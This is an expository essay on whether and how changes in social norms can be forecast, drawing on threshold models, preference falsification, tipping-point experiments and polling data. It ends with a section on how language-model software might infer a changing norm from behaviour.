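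Even if a forecaster knew everyone's threshold in a city, meaning the number of others who must be rioting before a person joins in, she might not be able to predict what one crowd would do. Suppose 1 per cent of the city has each threshold from 0 to 99, and crowds of 100 form at random. The probability that a crowd contains nobody with threshold 0 is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37 per cent, and in that case nobody riots. The probability that it contains exactly one such person and nobody with threshold 1, so that he riots alone, is about 14 per cent. So at most one person riots in just over half of all crowds, although other crowds from the same city may riot on a large scale.

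Whether a norm spreads also depends on who knows whom. A woman with a threshold of 50 per cent stays out when 48 people out of 100 have joined. But suppose 20 of the 100 are her friends, 15 of those friends have joined, and she gives a friend twice the weight of a stranger. She then counts 63 out of 120, or 52.5 per cent, and joins. Granovetter thought such effects might explain why the same family planning programme could succeed in one village and fail in another with nearly identical average preferences.

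Real people don't follow their thresholds as strictly as the people in this model, and their whims can make groups easier to predict. Macy and Evtushenko (2020), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II*, simulated groups of 100 people with an average threshold of 25 and a standard deviation of 12.2. When everyone followed their thresholds exactly, about a quarter of the groups changed almost completely and the rest hardly changed. When people deviated from their thresholds about 3 per cent of the time on average, the groups changed completely within about 25 rounds. Someone would join a little early, which filled the gap where the process would otherwise have stopped.

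But groups of ten remained hard to predict. In some groups that would reliably have failed to change for lack of instigators, whims made the outcome less predictable, because an impulsive act sometimes set off an unexpected change. Whims never stopped a change that would otherwise have succeeded. Macy and Evtushenko therefore suggest that unexpected successes are more likely to come from people acting out of character, and unexpected failures from the particular mix of people in the group.

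### Preference falsification and 1989

Granovetter admitted that thresholds are difficult to measure before people act. The economist Timur Kuran pointed out that people also often misreport the preferences behind their thresholds, which he called preference falsification. His best-known illustration comes from the Czech playwright Václav Havel, who described a greengrocer in a communist country with a sign in his window saying "Workers of the world, unite!" The greengrocer doesn't care about the workers of the world. He displays the sign because he might get into trouble if he didn't. But his customers, who are expected to put up signs of their own, see a shop that supports the regime.

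In Kuran's theory, a person who openly opposes the regime risks a penalty, which shrinks as more people join her. If she pretends to support it, she suffers the discomfort of lying, which is worse the more she dislikes the regime. Her threshold is the point at which pretending becomes worse than the penalty. Nobody else can observe this threshold, and she may not know it herself.

Kuran imagined ten citizens, each with a threshold, the percentage of citizens who must openly oppose the regime before that person will join them. The thresholds are 0, 20, 20, 30, 40, 50, 60, 70, 80 and 100 per cent, so at first only the first citizen opposes the regime openly. Then an unpleasant encounter with an official lowers the second citizen's threshold from 20 to 10. She joins the first, which raises the opposition to 20 per cent, so the third joins, and the opposition grows until it includes 90 per cent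 of the citizens. If the third citizen's threshold had been 30, only the second would have joined after the same encounter. Before the encounter, no pollster or secret policeman could have told the two societies apart, because each had one open opponent in ten.

This is roughly how Kuran explained the revolutions of 1989 in *Now out of Never* (1991). By hiding their dislike of communist governments, East Europeans had misled everyone, including one another, about how strong those governments were. On 7 October 1989 East Germany celebrated its fortieth anniversary with a military parade in Berlin. The Bertelsmann Foundation's *Demonstrations, Democracy and Dreams Deferred* reports that more than 10,000 people demonstrated that evening in Plauen, a medium-sized town in Saxony. According to the German journal APuZ (2019), 70,000 people demonstrated in Leipzig two days later and 500,000 in Berlin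 on 4 November, five days before the Wall fell.

In early 1990 the Allensbach Institute, a polling organisation, asked East Germans whether they had expected, a year earlier, such a peaceful revolution. Five per cent said yes, 18 per cent said yes, but not so quickly, and 76 per cent said it had completely surprised them. People tend to believe afterwards that they saw an event coming, so the true share who were surprised may have been even higher.

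West Germans could speak freely, but most did not foresee reunification either. *Survey Results on German Reunification (1951-89)*, from German History in Documents and Images, reports that in 1989 only 6 per cent definitely expected the country to reunite in the foreseeable future, and 17 per cent thought it probable. They were judging East Germany largely by what its citizens said and did in public.

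Kuran also explained why such a revolution looks inevitable afterwards. *Sparks and prairie fires* (1989) argues that a revolution exposes many hidden conflicts. People who had kept quiet can now describe their grievances, and some who joined late have reason to claim that they had always been opponents. A historian who collects this evidence will wonder how anyone failed to foresee the revolution. According to APuZ, the familiar story of 1989 hardly conveys that the outcome was uncertain, though the Chinese army had killed protesters in Beijing only four months before the Leipzig march.

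Not everyone accepts this account of the protesters. Opp, Voss and Gern, in *Origins of a Spontaneous Revolution*, surveyed 1,300 residents of Leipzig in 1990 and concluded that people had joined the protests partly because they overestimated their chances. Since the protesters won, this presumably means that their hopes went beyond the evidence they had at the time. The political scientist Lohmann objected that the survey data were inadequate, and Opp replied that her formal model made unrealistic assumptions and used too little data. Hindsight may also have distorted the survey answers, because people who had just won could easily remember being more confident than they had been. But if Opp and his colleagues are right, a forecaster in 1988 would have had to measure people's optimism as well as their discontent.

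Kuran's theory is hard to test because it explains a sudden collapse by opinions that nobody recorded beforehand. It could account for a regime's fall by citizens' hidden opposition, and for its survival by thresholds that were not distributed in a way that would start a cascade. A computer model in *When Do Institutions Suddenly Collapse?* shows at least that the theory, with some refinements, produces the right pattern of rare but sweeping cascades. The best direct evidence would come from anonymous surveys taken before a change, but regimes that punish dissent seldom permit them.

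### Pluralistic ignorance

Pluralistic ignorance is a state of a group in which most members privately reject a norm, but each of them wrongly believes that most of the others accept it. It often results from preference falsification by individuals, because people take each other's public statements at face value.

Granovetter gives an example from the sociologist David Matza's interviews with delinquent boys. Most of the boys did not think it right to break the law, and did not particularly want to. But a boy who admitted this would have lost status, so when others stole a car he went along. A boy in such a gang thinks all the others are willing to steal, and has no way of knowing that they think the same of him.

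People can also hide their preferences when there is no pluralistic ignorance. In a dictatorship, everybody may know that everybody else hates the government, and still keep quiet because they fear the police. Telling them what their neighbours think would change little, because they need to know what their neighbours are about to do. In a 2019 talk at the Carnegie Council, the American legal scholar Cass Sunstein described research on Chinese social media that fits this distinction. Censors generally left criticism of the government alone but removed posts calling on people to meet at a particular time and place. People who read criticism learn that others share their opinion, but those who read a call to meet also learn that others will act.

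Pluralistic ignorance can also arise when people hide what they do rather than what they think. In Granovetter's example, women in a village may use contraception secretly because each fears being known as one of only a few who do. Enough women may be using it to meet many of their neighbours' thresholds, but the neighbours do not know this and so do not start using it themselves.

If pluralistic ignorance sustains a norm, the norm may change quickly once people learn what others privately think, as an experiment with young husbands in Saudi Arabia suggests. A forecaster could in principle detect this with an anonymous survey. If people are silent out of fear, the forecaster could learn from the same survey that they are unhappy, but not whether they would ever risk acting on it.

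### Views that a weakened norm releases or creates

In the accounts so far, people already held the opinions they were hiding and were waiting until it was safe to voice them. Sunstein (2019), in *Growing outrage*, argues that when a norm weakens, people may also form opinions they did not have before, and he illustrates each possibility with a story.

In the late 1980s Sunstein saw an elderly law professor at Columbia stroking a student's hair. When Sunstein told the student that the professor should not have done it, she said it was fine. Half an hour later she came to his office in tears and said that the professor did it all the time and it was horrible, but she begged Sunstein not to tell anyone. Sunstein thinks many women felt like this before the term "sexual harassment" existed. When the norm changed, this released anger they had been suppressing.

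In 2015, some students at Harvard Law School asked Sunstein what he thought of the seal, and he did not at first realize that they meant the school's official seal, which came from a slave-owner. Hardly anyone had minded the seal before 2014, but it then drew protests, and the school dropped it in 2016. The students had not been hiding an objection to the seal before the protests. Sunstein puts the movement against smoking and the rise of Nazism in the same group of cases, where people had not been hiding their views beforehand.

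An anonymous survey at Columbia might have uncovered the student's anger, but a survey at Harvard in 2013 would have found no strong opinions about the seal, because there weren't any. The Harvard survey might have found strong feelings about racism, and Sunstein says a new norm usually has to build on values people already hold. A forecaster could therefore have known that students might protest about something, without being able to guess what.

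A slight leaning can become a firm position merely because people discuss it with others who share it. Sunstein and his colleagues asked about 3,000 adults to decide how severely to punish a defendant on a scale from 0 to 8, first alone and then in groups of six that had to agree. Groups whose members had favoured a mild punishment usually settled on one milder than their median answer, while groups whose members had favoured a severe punishment settled on a more severe one.

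Sunstein adds that some of those who express the new outrage may not feel it. They may be conforming to avoid trouble, like Havel's greengrocer, who put a Communist slogan in his shop window without believing in it. If so, a new norm can look as secure as the old one did while many people privately doubt it, and its reversal may also come as a surprise.

### Running history more than once

Chance might matter even if everyone were honest, but history happens only once, so it is hard to show that it could have gone differently. Matthew Salganik, Peter Dodds and Duncan Watts (2006) addressed this problem with an experiment that ran the same process several times. They built a website where 14,341 people, mostly teenagers, could listen to 48 songs by unknown bands, rate them and download the ones they liked. Some participants saw only the names of the bands and songs. The researchers randomly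 assigned the others to one of eight "worlds", where they could also see how many people in their own world had already downloaded each song. Every world began with the same songs and no downloads.

The researchers measured each song's quality by the choices of participants who worked alone. Where people could see the download counts, the popular songs became more popular and the unpopular ones less so, but the most popular songs differed from world to world. "Lockdown" by 52metro, which ranked 26th of the 48 songs in quality, came first in one world and 40th in another. A song among the five best in quality had only about a 50 per cent chance of finishing in the top five for downloads. When the researchers repeated the experiment with the songs listed in order of popularity, which made the counts more noticeable, success became even more unequal and harder to predict.

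Participants were assigned at random and had no reason to lie about a song, so differences between the audiences and hidden preferences can't explain much of this. A few early listeners happened to download one song rather than another, and later listeners followed them. But quality still mattered. The best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, so chance had the most influence on the many songs in between.

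Michael Macy and three colleagues (2019) applied the same design to politics in *Opinion Cascades and the Unpredictability of Partisan Polarization*. Across two experiments, 4,581 American Democrats and Republicans gave their opinions on issues too new or obscure to have a party line, such as whether to use artificial intelligence to catch online criminals. In some worlds, participants could see which party's supporters had so far favoured each proposal more, while in others they answered without this information.

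The parties disagreed much more in the worlds where people could see how others had answered, but which party took which side varied. In one world, Democrats favoured using artificial intelligence against online criminals and Republicans favoured teaching classic books, while in another the parties' positions were reversed. The first few people to answer set the pattern, and later participants took the side that seemed to belong to their party. Someone who saw only one of these worlds might have attributed the division to the parties' deepest values, and could have explained the opposite result just as well.

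This result challenges the view that moral divisions follow from principles. Macy and his colleagues suggest that some real political divisions may have begun in the same accidental way. But the experiments can't show how many, because the researchers deliberately chose issues on which people had no settled opinion and little at stake. A Republican who learns that her party favours classic books gives up nothing by agreeing, but a gay man in 1960 would not have come to favour the laws against him just because the first people he asked favoured them.

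### Timing, direction and prediction in principle

People who call the spread of norms unpredictable may mean that nobody can predict when a change will come, that nobody can predict its direction, or that no amount of information would make prediction possible. The evidence for these three claims differs a great deal.

The claim about timing has the most support. In Granovetter's model, a change that is about to spread through a population can look much like one that has stalled, and in Kuran's model, nobody can see the thresholds. The East German survey fits this claim, although it concerns a government rather than a moral norm. Even if the timing is unpredictable, people can still know that a norm is vulnerable. Someone who had learned in 1985 that most East Germans despised their government could reasonably have said that it might fall suddenly, without being able to name the decade.

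The direction of a new norm seems to be unpredictable mainly where people have no strong interest or opinion beforehand. Macy's participants could end up on either side of a new issue, and Sunstein's students might have protested about something other than the seal. But once women could safely complain about harassment, any change was likely to be towards less of it. The music experiment also suggests that clear preferences limit the effect of chance. I am less sure that this holds for moral norms. A listener can judge a song in three minutes, but most people have never lived without the norms they grew up with, so early luck can probably sustain a bad norm for much longer than a bad song.

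In his Carnegie Council talk, Sunstein said that nobody would be able to predict large social movements until roughly 2035, because nobody could collect enough data on people's preferences, thresholds and interactions. He suggested more tentatively that such prediction will never be possible. Internet searches may reveal what people privately want, but a movement also depends on who says what to whom and exactly when.

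The evidence does not show that the spread of a norm is impossible to predict. Granovetter's original model has no random element, so anyone who knew every person's threshold could calculate the outcome exactly. Estimates of the thresholds may also be enough. In 1977, David Dozier tested the model on records of when women in 23 Korean villages first used family planning. He used 18 of the villages to estimate how a woman's threshold depended on characteristics such as her background, then predicted the outcome in the other five. The model predicted far better than ordinary statistical methods when these characteristics explained more than half of the variation in thresholds, but it did worse when they explained less. Granovetter warns that this was not a true forecast, because some of the characteristics could not have been measured before the women made their decisions.

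The music experiment shows a firmer limit on prediction. Every world began with the same songs and drew its listeners from the same population, so a forecaster who knew only the quality of the songs and the tastes of that population could not have predicted which song would win in a particular world. She might have done much better after seeing the first hundred downloads. Much of what looks unpredictable in principle may therefore be unpredictable only at the start, and get easier to predict as people's early choices become visible.

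Unlike a weather forecast, a forecast about norms can also change what it predicts, because people can read it and respond. If the East German government had believed a prediction that it would fall in 1989, it might have arrested the first marchers or opened the border earlier. A convincing forecast that most people will soon stop following a norm also weakens the expectation that others will follow it, which the norm depends on.

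## How far norm change can be forecast

A forecast of norm change is easiest to test when researchers create the norm themselves. *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention* (Centola, Becker and colleagues, 2018) reports an experiment that did this with 194 people in ten online groups of 20 to 30. In each round, the website sorted a group into random pairs, showed both partners the same photograph of a face, and asked each to type a name for it. Each partner earned 10 cents if the names matched and lost 10 cents if they didn't. Players learned only what their latest partner had typed, but soon nearly everyone in a group was using the same name.

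Confederates of the researchers then began typing a different name, such as "Mary", and kept to it whatever anyone else typed. In five groups this committed minority made up at most 21 per cent of the group, and by the last round only 6 per cent of the other members, on average, were using the new name. In the other five groups it made up between 25 and 31 per cent, and most of the other members switched. In one comparison between two groups, the minority that succeeded had only one more confederate than the minority that failed.

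### Why about a quarter was enough

Centola and colleagues had predicted a figure near 25 per cent from a simple model, when other estimates ranged from 10 to 40 per cent. Each simulated person remembers which names her last few partners used, and uses the most common one. When each person remembered about twelve partners, the model correctly predicted 80 per cent of the real players' choices.

A committed quarter of a group can change what the other three-quarters do. Suppose a quarter of a large group always says "Mary", while everyone else starts by saying "Anna" but switches if at least seven of their last twelve partners said "Mary". By chance, about 1 person in 70 will meet that condition at any moment. Each person who switches makes "Mary" a little more common, so others become more likely to switch. If the committed minority is only 15 per cent, about 1 person in 1,500 will meet the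 condition, and she will probably switch back before anyone follows her.

A longer memory makes such lucky runs rarer, so the minority has to be larger. In the simulations, it needed just over 10 per cent of the population when people remembered four partners, and 40 per cent when they remembered a hundred. Group size mainly affected how exact the prediction was. In a group of 20, each added confederate raises the minority's share by five percentage points, and chance can decide the outcome. In simulated populations of 1,000 to 100,000, the required share settled at 24.2 per cent. It also depended on people's preferences, and less than 10 per cent was enough if they liked the new name twice as much as the old one.

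*Mobility, Memory, and Network Structure in Agent-Based Models of Convention Tipping* (Shymanski, Springer and Sen, 2026) simulates people who copy the majority of their neighbours. A committed minority that stayed in one place needed roughly 25 per cent of the population to change the convention, but letting its members move around even slightly cut this about tenfold. Allowing more time also lowered the threshold, and in many versions of the model the minority always won eventually. A threshold percentage therefore means little without information on how long the minority has and whom it meets.

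A name for a face also lacks most of what makes a moral norm hard to change. No player had grown up saying "Anna" or thought it wicked to say "Mary", and nobody profited from the old name as slaveholders profited from slavery. The confederates had no jobs or friends to lose, so they could keep breaking the convention until the game ended, and no committed minority opposed them. Players switched names to earn their next 10 cents, whereas a person with a moral conviction may keep it after everyone around her has given it up. Centola and colleagues warn that the 25 per cent threshold is not universal.

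### A norm that costs something to leave

*Predicting Social Tipping and Norm Change in Controlled Experiments* (Andreoni, Nikiforakis and Siegenthaler, 2020; journal version 2021) studied something closer to a moral norm, because people had a good reason to change but the first to do so were penalized. The study placed 1,020 students in 54 experimental societies, nearly all of 20 people. In each period, every student met a random partner and chose blue or green. At first everyone earned more from blue, so blue became the norm. But in every period each student had some chance of switching to a preference for green, and eventually everyone would have earned more from green.

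When two partners chose different colours, both paid a penalty. The penalty for choosing a colour grew with the number of people choosing the other one, so the first students to try green paid the most. Everyone knew how preferences were shifting, so pluralistic ignorance could not keep the old norm in place.

The researchers used a version of Granovetter's threshold model. Let *b* be what a person gains by choosing the colour she prefers, *p* the largest possible penalty, and *f* the share of others who have changed to green. Choosing green instead of blue raises her expected penalty by *p*(1 − 2*f*). Green becomes the better choice when *b* exceeds that amount, so the tipping point is

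*f* = 0.5 − 0.5*b*/*p*.

For example, if *p* is 10 and *b* is 1.4, the tipping point is 43 per cent. Raising *b* to 4 lowers it to 30 per cent.

However, somebody has to change before the tipping point, and a person may do so if she thinks her example will lead others to change sooner. Let *γ* be the number of rounds by which she expects to hasten the change. Her threshold is then 0.5 − 0.5(1 + *γ*)*b*/*p*, and if this is below zero she will go first. Andreoni and colleagues estimated that *γ* averaged 1.73, with a standard deviation of 1.91. With those figures, about 55 per cent of people who prefer green would go first when the tipping point is 30 per cent, but only about 1 per cent would when it is 43 per cent. The model therefore predicts almost certain change when the tipping point is below 35 per cent and almost none when it is much higher.

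These are the results for all nine conditions:

| Condition | Tipping point | Societies that changed |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 43% | 0 of 6 |
| Larger gain from changing | 30% | 6 of 6 |
| Smaller penalty | 23% | 5 of 6 |
| Members set the penalty | 40% on average | 1 of 6 |
| Opinion poll | 43% | 5 of 6 |
| Public information about preferences | 43% | 4 of 6 |
| Smaller society | 43% | 3 of 6 |
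| Reward for leading the change | 43% | 3 of 6 |
| Faster feedback | 43% | 1 of 6 |

The model correctly predicted whether the norm would change in 23 of the 24 societies in the first four conditions. The researchers had partly fitted the model to these results, but it still did well when they fitted it to half the conditions and used it to predict the rest. It also gave the right outcome for all ten of Centola's groups.

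The other thirty societies, where the tipping point was always 43 per cent, are a check on that success. A forecaster who knew only this figure would have predicted no change in any of them, but sixteen changed. The interventions had altered what people expected of one another, which the tipping point does not measure.

The poll and the public information worked best. In the poll, students stated which colour they preferred at a time when a clear majority was likely to prefer green. In the public information condition, students read in the instructions which colour most people preferred in each period, based on earlier societies. Neither measure changed anyone's payments. Nine of these twelve societies changed according to the working paper, and ten according to Andreoni and colleagues' later summary. Students already knew roughly how preferences were shifting, so the poll probably helped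 more by giving them a shared moment at which to expect others to act than by informing them.

When students set the penalties themselves, they set them too high for the norm to change. Those who still preferred blue began by penalising anyone who chose green. Students who preferred green then raised the penalties too, because a failed attempt at change was expensive for everyone who met the person attempting it. Those who had just lost a lot of money this way were especially likely to raise them. As a result, societies kept a norm that nearly all their members wanted to drop.

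Faster feedback about what others were doing, such as social media provides, did not speed up change. Would-be leaders mostly saw that nobody was following them, and they made fewer attempts. The students who led change tended to be more tolerant of risk and to dislike conformity. Even when their attempts succeeded, most of them would have earned more if everyone had stuck to blue throughout.

### Measuring what the experimenters already knew

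Andreoni and colleagues could calculate the tipping point before the experiment began because they had set the students' payments. They also knew how fast preferences were changing and who could meet whom, and each student belonged to only one society. A forecaster doing the same for a village norm against divorce would have to quantify the effects of a mother-in-law's disapproval and a customer's decision to shop elsewhere. She would also have to guess whether the villagers care more about their neighbours or about cousins in the city.

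Researchers have begun to estimate in advance how many others must adopt something before a given person will. In *Integrating behavioural experimental findings into dynamical models to inform social change interventions*, Tănase, Algesheimer and Mariani (2026) asked about 300 people to choose among messaging apps and about 300 others to choose among policies on carbon capture. Each option showed the share of friends or peers who already used or supported it. The researchers estimated how much each person disliked an option compared with choosing none, then divided this by the weight that person gave to other people's choices. If an app falls 3 points short of what someone has now, and each 10 per cent of her friends who use it adds 1 point, her threshold is 30 per cent.

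These thresholds were better than randomly picked ones at predicting choices the researchers had set aside. That is a weak test, and the choices were hypothetical, so they had no social consequences. The difference between the two topics is more useful for understanding moral norms. Others' choices could sway a person's decision in 61 per cent of cases involving apps, but in only 20 per cent of those involving energy policy. In the rest, the person would accept or refuse the option whatever their peers did. If moral questions are more like policies than apps, many people will have no threshold for a campaign to reach. Forecasters also cannot use thresholds from one issue to predict another.

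### What husbands in Riyadh believed about each other

A forecaster can sometimes do without thresholds if she knows that people misjudge each other's views. Leonardo Bursztyn, Alessandra González and David Yanagizawa-Drott (2020), in *Misperceived Social Norms*, tested this with about 500 married men aged 18 to 35 in Riyadh, Saudi Arabia, where custom gave a husband a large say in whether his wife took a job. The men came in groups of about thirty from the same part of the city, and many knew one another.

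In an anonymous survey, 87 per cent of the men said that women should be allowed to work outside the home, but about three-quarters of them underestimated how many of the others in the room agreed. The researchers told half of the men the true figure for their group. Each man then chose between a gift card and signing his wife up for a job-matching service. Of the men who were told the true figure, 32 per cent chose the service, compared with 23 per cent of those who were not.

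Three to five months later, the researchers telephoned the men. About 16 per cent of the wives of informed husbands had applied for a job outside the home, compared with 6 per cent of the other wives. More of them had also had an interview, but the difference in how many were working was too small to be sure of.

So the survey revealed a norm with weak private support, and correcting the mistake moved behaviour in the expected direction. But 68 per cent of the informed men still took the gift card, so a forecaster who treated the 87 per cent as a prediction of behaviour would have been very wrong. Some wives may not have wanted a job, and some husbands may have approved of women working in general but not of their own wives doing so.

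She also could not have learned from the husbands what the Saudi government was about to do. It let women drive in 2018 and loosened other restrictions soon afterwards. The share of Saudi women working or looking for work rose from about 20 per cent in late 2018 to about 33 per cent two years later. Private support probably made it easier for families to accept these reforms, but the timing depended on a small number of officials.

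### Cutting in Sudan

Gerry Mackie also applied his account of foot-binding to female genital cutting. If parents cut their daughters because other families expect it of a bride, each community should have a tipping point, a share of families practicing cutting above which every family has a reason to cut and below which none does. In most communities, then, either nearly all girls or hardly any should be cut.

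In their 2015 study *Female genital cutting without a cutting norm*, Efferson, Vogt and colleagues looked for this pattern in 45 communities in the Sudanese state of Gezira. Parents might not say truthfully whether their daughters had been cut, so the researchers relied on a local custom. Families put henna on a girl's feet when she is cut, usually in the summer before she starts primary school, so the researchers could see which girls arrived at school with painted feet.

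Quartz's *We don't really know what motivates families to circumcise their daughters* reports that cutting rates in the communities were neither very high nor very low, so the communities did not divide into two kinds. It quotes Efferson as saying that families who cut and families who did not were living "right next to each other".

The finding matters because aid agencies had been organising public declarations, where families promise together to stop cutting, much as members of China's pledge associations made their promises together. In theory, a large enough declaration takes the community past a tipping point, and the remaining families stop too. But if families differ as much as they seemed to in Gezira, a declaration may attract only families already inclined to stop. Vogt told the University of Zurich that the remaining families have important private reasons for cutting, which have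 little to do with being like their neighbours.

Efferson said in the World Economic Forum's *What will it take to end FGM?* (2015) that pressure to conform may exist to some extent, but that families' reasons for their decisions also vary enormously. He told the journalist Rasha Dewedar that his team had not tested any intervention and could not say which works best.

A defender of Mackie could also argue that the researchers looked at the wrong groups. If families marry within clans, and several clans share a village, nearly all or nearly none of the families in each clan might follow the practice, while the village as a whole looks mixed. In Granovetter's model, participation can also settle at a middling level when people's thresholds vary enough. The study therefore counts against the simple version of the theory, in which all families in a place want to match one another. But a forecast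 of sudden, complete abandonment would depend on that version.

### When tipping leaves people worse off

Even an accurate forecast of tipping would not show that a campaign should aim for it. *When norm change hurts* (Efferson, Ehret and colleagues, 2024) uses two mathematical models to study societies whose members want different things. In some cases, a strategy that left people permanently divided between the old practice and the new one produced more total welfare than a strategy that converted everyone.

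For example, suppose 70 people in a village of 100 would each gain 3 from a new practice, and the other 30 would each lose 8. If pressure to conform makes everyone adopt it, the village gains 210 and loses 240, a net loss of 30. If the 30 keep to the old practice, the 70 still gain 210, and the village is better off than with complete change as long as the loss from friction between the two groups is less than 240. As in the models, the outcome depends heavily on the people who most dislike changing.

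Applying this to genital cutting requires care, because parents resist the change while their children suffer from the practice. If we base the calculation on parents' wishes, we could conclude that some families should be left alone even though their daughters would suffer. The argument for living with disagreement is much stronger for norms about dress or greetings, where each person mostly decides for herself.

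*When norm change hurts* describes another difficulty for forecasting. A small campaign aimed at one part of a society can cause tipping where a larger one aimed at another part does not, so a forecaster who knows only a campaign's budget may predict the opposite of what happens.

### Same-sex marriage and the direction of opinion

American opinion on same-sex marriage is probably the best-documented moral change of recent decades, and it shows how unreliable a simple forecast can be. Gallup found 27 per cent in favour in 1996 and 53 per cent in 2011. A straight line through those two results gives 70 per cent for 2021, which is what Gallup found. But support was 44 per cent in 2010, and a line from 1996 to that year gives only 57 per cent for 2021. The line through the 1996 and 2011 results gives 77 per cent for 2025, when Gallup found 68 per cent, down from a peak of 71 per cent in 2022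 and 2023. Support among Republicans fell from 55 per cent in 2021 to 41 per cent in 2025.

In April 2009 the statistician Nate Silver used past state referendums to estimate that support for banning same-sex marriage was falling by slightly less than two percentage points a year. His model put Maine among the states that would already reject a ban. That November, Maine voters repealed the state's new same-sex marriage law by 53 per cent to 47. Opinion moved in the direction Silver forecast, but Maine voters did not approve same-sex marriage until 2012, three years later than his model implied.

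Stockholm University's *New scientific model can predict moral and political development* describes how Pontus Strimling and his colleagues tried to explain why moral opinion moves in one direction. They studied 74 moral issues and argued that a position gains support over time if the arguments for it appeal to fairness or the prevention of harm. The more strongly the arguments appeal to these values, the faster support grows. Arguments for same-sex marriage mostly appeal to fairness, while those against it appeal to authority and purity. On euthanasia and banning pornography, both sides have strong arguments about fairness or harm, so opinion moves more slowly. These predictions fitted 44 years of American polling well.

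The proposed mechanism is that arguments about harm and fairness persuade both liberals and conservatives, while arguments about authority, loyalty and purity persuade mainly conservatives. For example, a reform might start with the support of 50 out of 100 liberals and 50 out of 100 conservatives. If both sides argue equally hard for a year, arguments about fairness might win over 4 opponents in each group, while arguments about purity win back 4 conservatives and no liberals. The reform would gain 4 supporters overall, raising its support from 50% to 52%.

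Jansson and Strimling (2025) tested this mechanism in *Susceptibility to Moral Arguments Among Liberals and Conservatives* by giving 375 people arguments about nine moral issues, and the results supported it. Strimling calls the effect a "moral tilt" in the Institute for Futures Studies' *Built-in moral tilt in the public debate*. An experiment can show that the arguments have different effects on people who read them, but not how often people hear them or whether the effects last for years.

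Prohibition does not fit the theory well. Its supporters also appealed to harm and could point to real victims, yet the norm they established did not last. Ideas of harm also change, so a forecaster who relies on today's may misjudge which arguments will persuade people in 2060. The polling data come from one country during a period when opinion mostly became more liberal, so almost any theory that predicted liberal gains would have done well. Correctly predicting which issues would shift faster was a harder test. The theory would not have predicted the recent fall in Republican support for same-sex marriage, though a few years of polling is too short a period to refute a claim about change over decades.

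*Appropriateness ratings of everyday behaviors in the United States* gives some independent support over a longer period. It compared ratings of 14 kinds of behaviour, such as arguing and fighting, from 1974 and 2023. Americans had become somewhat stricter overall, and most of all about behaviour with negative effects on others. An index of how each behaviour affects other people and the person doing it explained 64 per cent of the variation in how much the ratings changed. When the two parts were analysed separately, only the negative effects on others mattered. The set of behaviours is small, but the researchers had predicted the result, and the decline of indoor smoking fits it.

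Norms can easily weaken over shorter periods. In the experiment reported in *Contagion and escalation of rule violations*, seeing others break a rule made people much more likely to break it, while seeing others follow it had little effect. Simulations based on these results suggested that a minority who respond to small violations with larger ones can badly reduce a group's compliance. Someone who watched a norm for a month might therefore see it erode, even if society becomes stricter about harmful behaviour over fifty years.

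### Experts and straight lines

*Insights into the accuracy of social scientists' forecasts of societal change* (Grossmann et al., 2023) reports two tournaments that tested whether social scientists could forecast such change better than a straight line drawn from past data. In the first, which began in spring 2020, 86 teams received data on past trends and made monthly forecasts for the following year on topics such as political polarisation, life satisfaction, and racial and gender bias in the United States. In the second, six months later, 120 teams made new or revised forecasts.

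Three simple methods served as benchmarks for the social scientists' forecasts. One predicts that each month will equal the historical average, another uses a random walk that starts from the latest figure, and the third extends the past trend in a straight line. On average, the social scientists did no better than these methods or the combined forecasts of 802 members of the public. Teams did better if they knew the particular subject, came from several disciplines, relied on past data, and used simpler models.

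The tournaments began during a pandemic, when forecasting was difficult, and most attitudes change so little in a year that "the same as last month" is hard to beat. Experts might have more of an advantage in forecasts over ten or twenty years. But simple methods would miss a tipping point, and the results give no reason to think that experts in general would catch it. The results also show why a forecaster should write down a probability and a date in advance. We can tell that Silver's forecast for Maine was three years early because he named the state and the year, which we couldn't do if he had said only that a norm was "on the wrong side of history".

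### Forecasting conditions instead of dates

The evidence is more useful for forecasting whether a norm could change than when it will. In Riyadh, an anonymous survey found that most young husbands supported women working and that most underestimated how many others did. Researchers can also ask whether people would change their behaviour if their neighbours did, how severe the penalties are, and whether families need one another's cooperation, as they do when arranging marriages. A norm with little private support, light penalties and many people waiting for others to move is a good candidate for sudden change. In Gezira, where families seemed to have their own reasons for following the norm, a forecaster should expect slower and patchier change even if a campaign is popular.

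Nobody has yet shown that such measurements can predict the year a norm will collapse. Researchers can partly forecast the direction of change when one side has much better arguments about harm and fairness, but Republicans' recent change of mind shows that even a long trend can reverse within a few years. A sensible forecast would therefore be conditional. For example, a researcher might estimate a 70 per cent chance that most families in a district will let their daughters work within five years if officials publish the survey results and no employer retaliates. She could then compare outcomes in districts where officials published the results with those in districts where they did not.

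## What machines that learn social rules should do when the rules change

A forecaster who is unsure whether a norm will last can publish a probability and wait, but software that deals with people has to act on some view of their norms every day. Chatbots run on language models, programs that learn to predict text from vast amounts of human writing. Companies then adjust these models using people's ratings of their answers. Both the writing and the ratings reflect norms from when people produced them. If a norm later changes, somebody has to decide whether the software should follow the old one, the new one or neither.

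### Inferring a norm from behaviour

Suppose a company's software drafts letters and has to learn a rule for addressing married couples from 100 letters that people wrote themselves. Suppose also that 80 of those letters use the husband's name for both spouses, as in "Mr and Mrs John Hill", and the other 20 give each person's own name. The 80 letters fit three explanations equally well. The custom may be a firm norm that some people break, a dying norm that most people still follow, or a habit that nobody expects others to follow.

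The reactions to the 20 breaches are more informative. Four of them drew a disapproving remark. Assume that a breach draws disapproval 60 per cent of the time if the norm is firm, 20 per cent if it is dying, and 2 per cent if the custom is only a habit. If *q* is the chance that any one breach draws disapproval, the probability of exactly 4 remarks in 20 is

4,845 × *q*⁴ × (1 − *q*)¹⁶,

where 4,845 is the number of ways to pick 4 letters out of 20. If the three explanations were equally likely at the start, the probability of each one after seeing the data (its posterior) is its share of the total:

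| Explanation | Chance that a breach draws disapproval | Probability of 4 in 20 | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firm norm | 60% | 0.03% | 0.1% |
| Dying norm | 20% | 21.82% | 99.6% |
| Mere habit | 2% | 0.06% | 0.3% |

The calculation assumes that one of the three explanations is true, so the result is less conclusive than it looks. A new norm that had only begun to spread might also draw disapproval in 20 per cent of breaches. If the company added that as a fourth explanation, the dying norm and the new one would each have a probability of about 50 per cent, and the company could tell them apart only by using letters from earlier years. The company also can't tell whether some of the 16 silent recipients disapproved but were too polite to say so.

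Better data would not show whether the norm ought to disappear. Suppose the same software drafts advertisements for used cars, and sellers customarily mention any faults they know about. If 80 sellers out of 100 do so, and 4 of the other 20 receive complaints, the calculation again gives 99.6 per cent for a dying norm. Many people would be glad to see the first norm go, but few buyers would want sellers to stop disclosing faults.

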